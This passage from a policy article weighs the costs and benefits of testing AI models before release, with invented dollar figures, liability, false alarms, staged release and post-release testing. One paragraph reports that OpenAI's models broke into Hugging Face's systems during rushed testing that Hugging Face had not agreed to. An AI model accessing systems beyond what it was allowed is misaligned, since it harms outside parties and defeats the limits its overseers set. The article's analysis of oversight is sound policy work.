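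Nobody knows the chance of a flaw or its cost precisely, and changing either estimate can greatly change the answer. With a 0.2% chance of a flaw, the first 20 extra days are worth only $200,000 a day. With a 2% chance and a loss of $100 billion, they are worth $20 million a day. CAISI cannot use the calculation to decide how long to test a real model, but the calculation does show which disagreements matter. Two people who agree about the quality of a test may want very different delays because one expects far worse accidents.

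It also shows why a developer may stop testing too soon. If the company in the example expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the 20 days would be worth $200,000 a day to it and $2 million a day to the public. Making developers liable for more of the harm would narrow that gap. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that "robust legal liability" was part of the only way to reduce the risks. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for other obligations. Liability works badly if the loss is larger than the company can pay.

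### Findings that nobody acts on

The $40 million assumed that the developer fixes every flaw the assessors find. In practice it may dispute the finding, or decide that a launch date matters more. The chance of preventing the harm is the chance of finding the flaw multiplied by the chance that someone then acts. With the same invented model:

| Chance of finding the flaw | Chance that someone acts | Chance of preventing the harm | Expected saving |
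|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 36% | $72 million |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | $60 million |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | $72 million |
| 60% | 90% | 54% | $108 million |

A shorter test whose results the company usually acts on does more good than a longer one whose results it ignores half the time. The longer test saves $12 million less, even before counting the cost of 20 days' delay. It matches the shorter test only when the chance that the company acts on its results reaches 60%. A government that can either improve its tests or gain some power over what happens afterwards should therefore compare the two options before paying for more testing.

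A company that ignores a finding may have good reason to doubt it. Suppose that assessors examine 100 similar models, two of which have the flaw. If they have a 60% chance of detecting the flaw and raise a false alarm about 5% of the sound models, they would expect about 1.2 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so roughly four alarms in five would be wrong. The developer therefore needs evidence that its engineers can reproduce. Government testers gave OpenAI and Anthropic this kind of evidence in 2025, which probably helps explain why the companies fixed so much.

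The board committee may be the most useful part of the Joint Commitment because directors can order a repair or postpone a launch, which METR and CAISI cannot do. But directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money from a delay. The committee could reduce the resulting pressure by deciding before the tests which results would stop a release and by letting assessors report to it directly.

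### The case for moving faster

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. If a model would help doctors find tumours earlier, some patients will be diagnosed later because of a 20-day delay, and nobody may ever learn which ones.

A developer that delays release to test carefully may lose customers to one that tested for only a week, which would move people to a riskier product. A government requirement that every developer test for the same period would solve this without the competition-law problems that an agreement between companies to delay would raise. The requirement would also have to cover foreign developers, or customers could move to them instead.

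Delay can also hurt the people who defend computer networks. UK AISI estimates that defenders have four to seven months with a closed model before attackers can download a similar one, so a 20-day delay takes away between a tenth and a sixth of that time. This is a strong argument for giving defenders early access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access at the same time, because that would also help attackers.

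But much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who never used the product. Rushed testing can also cause the harm that testing is meant to prevent. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. According to Duball, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had not heeded staff concerns about model security months earlier, and that executives had pressed for faster testing, which was done without appropriate security checks. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the incident.

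Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters after the signing that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". There is a conflict in the week before a launch, when every extra day of testing causes a delay. Huang may be right over several years, since a disastrous model would drive away its developer's customers and invite regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the same document, has called for developers to slow down.

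### More testing for less delay

The trade-off is less severe if assessors start earlier. In the invented example, starting 20 days sooner, while the developer is still finishing the model, would gain the same $40 million without delaying the launch. Some of the work would be wasted because the model would change, but even if that removed a quarter of the benefit, the early start would still be worth $30 million. Government testers had this problem in 2024, when they received an early version of o1. Testers who start early therefore need time at the end to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

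Standing assessors also save time because a team that already has accounts, clearances and working software can begin on the first day. OpenAI's embedded assessments could allow this. But assessors who spend years inside a company may come to see its problems as the company does, or start hoping for a job there. Rotating them would help, as would a fund that all developers pay into, with someone other than the developers choosing who assesses whom.

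A standing government team needs enough staff to finish its reviews on time. Under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, and CAISI could not block a release in any case. The deadline protects companies from open-ended reviews, but it also means that a budget cut that left CAISI short of staff could weaken the law without Congress voting to change it.

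With a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and continues testing. Suppose a full delay would cost $3 million a day and the extra testing is worth $2 million a day. If early access for hospitals and network defenders avoided two-thirds of the cost of delay, the remaining cost would be $1 million a day and the testing would be worthwhile. The small group would also report faults that assessors had missed. For this to work, the developer must choose partners who will use the model well and can keep it secure.

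Testing after release does not delay the release, and it can catch problems that later updates introduce. CAISI probably found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent this way. But an attacker might have found them first, so this approach suits faults that do limited harm and that the developer can fix quickly. It cannot protect the public from a dangerous open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model can, however, offer it through its own servers while assessors test it, then publish the weights later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.
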